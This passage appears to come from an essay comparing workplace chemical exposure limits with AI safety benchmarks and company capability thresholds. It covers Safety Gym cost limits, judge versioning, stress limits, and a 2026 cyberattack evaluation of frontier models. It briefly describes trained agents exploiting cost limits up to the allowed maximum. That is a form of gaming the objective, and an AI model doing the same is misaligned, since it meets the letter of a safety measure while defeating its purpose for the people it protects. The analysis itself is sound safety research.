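Benchmark scores could carry similar warnings. Safety ratings dropped when judges knew that a user was vulnerable, which suggests that a single pass mark needs such a warning. It might list the kinds of user for whom nobody has checked the answers, and writing it would take almost no effort. Yet Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of 210 safety benchmarks state which risks they leave out. Warnings are still weak protection, because they help a hospital that is choosing a system but not a patient who has never seen the score.

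For each limit, ACGIH's list gives the effect the limit is meant to prevent and the approximate year of the last substantial review of its *Documentation*. A similar short record for a cost limit would give the injury it stands for, the reason for the number and the date someone last checked it. The limit of 25 in Safety Gym has no such record. For language models, the record would also need to include the judge's version, since a new judge can change what counts as unsafe even under the same rubric. Yu and colleagues recommend recording judge versions and rubrics exactly. They cite benchmarks that already update their material from news and forums, or repeat human evaluations every two months.

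A review date is useful only if someone carries out the review. By 2018, Australia had not reviewed its list of 644 exposure standards since the early 2000s, and Safe Work Australia reported that almost a third of them might be out of date.

### Shared premises

Exposure limits and cost limits also rest on similar assumptions. The saturation point that Ray and colleagues assume corresponds to the toxicologist's harmless dose, but toxicologists look for evidence of such a dose for each substance. If a chemical damages DNA and causes cancer by an unknown mechanism, Safe Work Australia assumes that it has no threshold until data suggest otherwise. If nobody has tested a chemical for DNA damage, the agency assumes that it causes none. Benchmarks generally follow the second rule, because a harm that no one has built into the cost counts as zero.

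Such assumptions can decide policy when data are scarce. US radiation rules have long been based on the assumption that any dose adds cancer risk in proportion to its size. In May 2025, an executive order told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider that assumption and adopt fixed limits. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* states that no new health evidence prompted the order. A benchmark designer who assumes saturation makes a similar choice, usually with less scrutiny.

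Both fields also add up harm over time. Wu and colleagues rely on Haber's law, which measures a dose as concentration multiplied by duration. The summed cost in a benchmark is similar, but a yes-or-no cost counts only duration and leaves out the equivalent of concentration. Even the full formula has limits, and ACGIH warns against using a model of this kind to justify exposure at eight times the daily limit for one hour followed by seven hours of clean air.

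The third similarity is that both kinds of limit are compromises with what is practical. Researchers choose cost limits that keep algorithms comparable, while regulators often choose exposure limits that industry can meet. OSHA's limit for silica dust, which causes lung disease, is 0.05 milligrams per cubic metre. OSHA considered this the lowest level that most of the affected operations could reasonably achieve, but *Exposure to Quartz in Finnish Workplaces Declined during the First Six Years* (Tuomi, Linnainmaa and Pennanen, 2018) quotes the agency's admission that it "finds significant risk remaining" at that level. A benchmark could be equally open by describing its limit as a setting for comparing algorithms, with no known relation to acceptable harm.

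### Where the comparison fails

Training algorithms exploit rules far more persistently than most employers do. In the speed-limit tasks described earlier, agents with a cost limit of 25 averaged between 22 and 28. In the Finnish workplaces that Tuomi and colleagues studied, average silica exposure between 2013 and 2017 was 22–50% of the legal limit, and the median was only 8–12%. The comparison is rough because the Finnish samples came from sites where hygienists were already carrying out surveys, and because a firm whose dust levels vary daily has to aim well below the limit to avoid exceeding it on a bad day. Still, employers have reasons to stay below a limit, such as lawsuits, staff complaints and conscience, and a reward function does not supply these.

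The hygienists' rules rely on judgment, which affects how well they would transfer to AI training. ACGIH calls its rule on peaks a rule of thumb and expects a trained hygienist to apply it with judgment. It also advises employers to avoid unnecessary exposure even when it is allowable according to a model. A training algorithm has no such judgment. If four peaks per episode carry no penalty and each one brings a little reward, the agent will learn to take all four. A designer who wants restraint below the limit has to build it into the objective, for example by adding a small penalty for every unit of cost.

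A simulator records every step, whereas hygienists can seldom measure everyone's exposure. Hewett (2007), in *Misinterpretation and Misuse of OELs*, describes a US strategy of measuring the most exposed workers on single shifts and inferring that their colleagues were protected too. A simulator's designer can also define the true harm, which a toxicologist has to discover, and so has less reason to use a crude limit than someone who doesn't know the dose-response curve. Ray and colleagues mention an earlier set of test environments, published by Leike and others in 2017, in which the agent received a visible reward but was judged by a hidden performance function. A benchmark could similarly train agents on a yes-or-no cost and then score them on a hidden, graded measure of harm. The difference between the two scores would show how much harm the simple cost had missed.

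Another objection is that most of these benchmarks exist to compare algorithms, not to certify that a system is safe. Ray and colleagues describe Safety Gym as a way to measure research progress. An arbitrary limit may be good enough for that purpose, because the comparison needs a shared limit but not a particular one. This is a fair defence of the designers, but not of everyone who uses the results. ACGIH intended its exposure limits as guidance for specialists, and governments turned them into law. Researchers who call an agent "safe" because its cost is below 25 similarly encourage readers to mistake a limit meant for comparing algorithms for a safety standard.

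The most serious difference is that few AI benchmarks have a record of people harmed comparable to the evidence behind exposure limits. Wu and colleagues could compare exposure with diagnoses made by panels of doctors, and the South African dust limit of 1916 was based on miners' chest X-rays. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve users' exposure to harm, because nobody has established how the score relates to what happens to users. They name MEDFAIR, which connects fairness scores to established measures of clinical performance, as a rare exception.

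Many chemical limits were based on little usable human data, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. For the whole 1976 list, Roach and Rappaport found 158 data sets that paired people's exposure with the harm they suffered. But a committee that set a poor limit could later learn from workers who became sick. Benchmark designers can learn this way only if someone records incidents and links them to the systems involved.

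AI systems also change faster than chemicals do. Benzene is the same substance it was in 1946, so evidence about it accumulates. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* acknowledges that new AI models keep appearing and that small changes can alter how safe they are. A study of harm from one model may provide little evidence about its successor. Evidence may accumulate more easily about a type of harm, such as bad medical advice, than about a particular system.

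### Exposure limits for stress

Some researchers want to set exposure limits for stress at work. Stress resembles the harms in language model benchmarks more closely than benzene does, because it has no concentration to measure, people respond to it differently, and its effects depend heavily on context. Pauli, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Requirements for occupational exposure limits in psychosocial risk assessment*, examined whether the methods used for chemicals could work for hazards such as excessive workload and bullying. They concluded that the two kinds of hazard differ less than people suppose. The effects of asbestos also depend on context, such as whether the worker smokes. Acrylamide, an industrial chemical, has one limit based on nerve damage and another based on cancer.

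Pauli and colleagues object to a common method of setting limits for stress, in which researchers measure depression or burnout on a continuous scale, divide people into healthy and ill at a cutoff, and look for the working conditions that best predict who falls on which side. They recommend using the full range of the data, because a cutoff may separate people who are almost identical and group together people who differ widely. Since a limit based on burnout identifies a harmful workplace only after it has made people ill, they would also look for the first signs of strain, such as fatigue and irritability. In a benchmark, this would mean recording near misses and mildly unsafe answers as well as clear failures.

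Two more of their criticisms apply directly to language models. Many proposed stress limits are cutoff scores on a particular questionnaire and do not carry over to others, just as a model's unsafe rate depends on the scorer. Another method compares each workplace with its industry average, which fails when conditions are bad across the whole industry. AILuminate's lower grades have the same weakness because they compare each system with a reference system.

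Pauli and colleagues suggest that the right limit for bullying, sexual harassment and violence may be zero rather than a graded one. They also want committees to set limits by reviewing all the evidence together, instead of relying on a single study with a single questionnaire. Their proposal is a plan for research, and they know of no established level of workplace stress below which harm does not occur. It supports the idea that methods from toxicology can guide the measurement of less tangible harms, but does not yet show that the resulting limits would protect anyone.

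### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

AI companies already use thresholds to make decisions about real systems. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's own safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the capability thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*.

Many of these thresholds are verbal. One of Anthropic's covers models that could "significantly help" well-supported teams make chemical or biological weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. In April 2026, the company wrote that many existing models already provide significant help if the phrase is read literally, but that this reading did not match the risks its policy was about and that it would probably change the wording. Anterola and colleagues conclude that Anthropic treats the wording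 as a "poor proxy" for the risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly argues that the phrase "meaningful uplift" identifies the right concern but lacks the numbers needed to enforce it consistently. A company that interprets its threshold by its purpose can avoid a false alarm, much as a hygienist can use judgment about an exposure limit, but outsiders then have no way to check whether a model has crossed the threshold.

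Different thresholds can also lead to different responses to the same ability. In one test, two models released in April 2026 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI classified its model as "High" risk and introduced extra safeguards. Mythos Preview did better but triggered nothing under Anthropic's framework, which then had no threshold for cyberattacks.

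Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, under which any model that can complete the full attack would need enhanced safeguards. They deliberately chose a yes-or-no test. No model before 2026 had completed the attack, so the first success marks a real change, and a company would find it harder to dispute than a cutoff such as 5%. Higher levels would cover more advanced abilities. The proposal also fixes the amount of computation a model may use, because success rates keep rising with more of it. Like the averaging time in an exposure limit, this amount is needed to interpret the result.

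Their rule for handling chance is less convincing. To avoid relying on one lucky attempt, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets this condition. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and 99% in 100. They do say that testers must fix the number in advance, but requiring several successes would protect better against a fluke.

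To compare thresholds that companies have worded differently, they translate them into expected harm per year:

expected harm = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per successful attack

They then adjust the result for how widely the model is available. With their illustrative inputs, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm from cybercrime. About 73% of this comes from phishing and other common attacks, most of them small. A threshold that counted only billion-dollar incidents would miss nearly all of these attacks, just as an event threshold misses many small doses. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves, and the estimate of total cybercrime behind the dollar figures could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat these figures as illustrations and do not base the yes-or-no test on them.

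For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number. Existing tests mostly measure how well a model helps with planning and information, and no agreed test covers the later stages of turning a biological agent into a weapon and releasing it.
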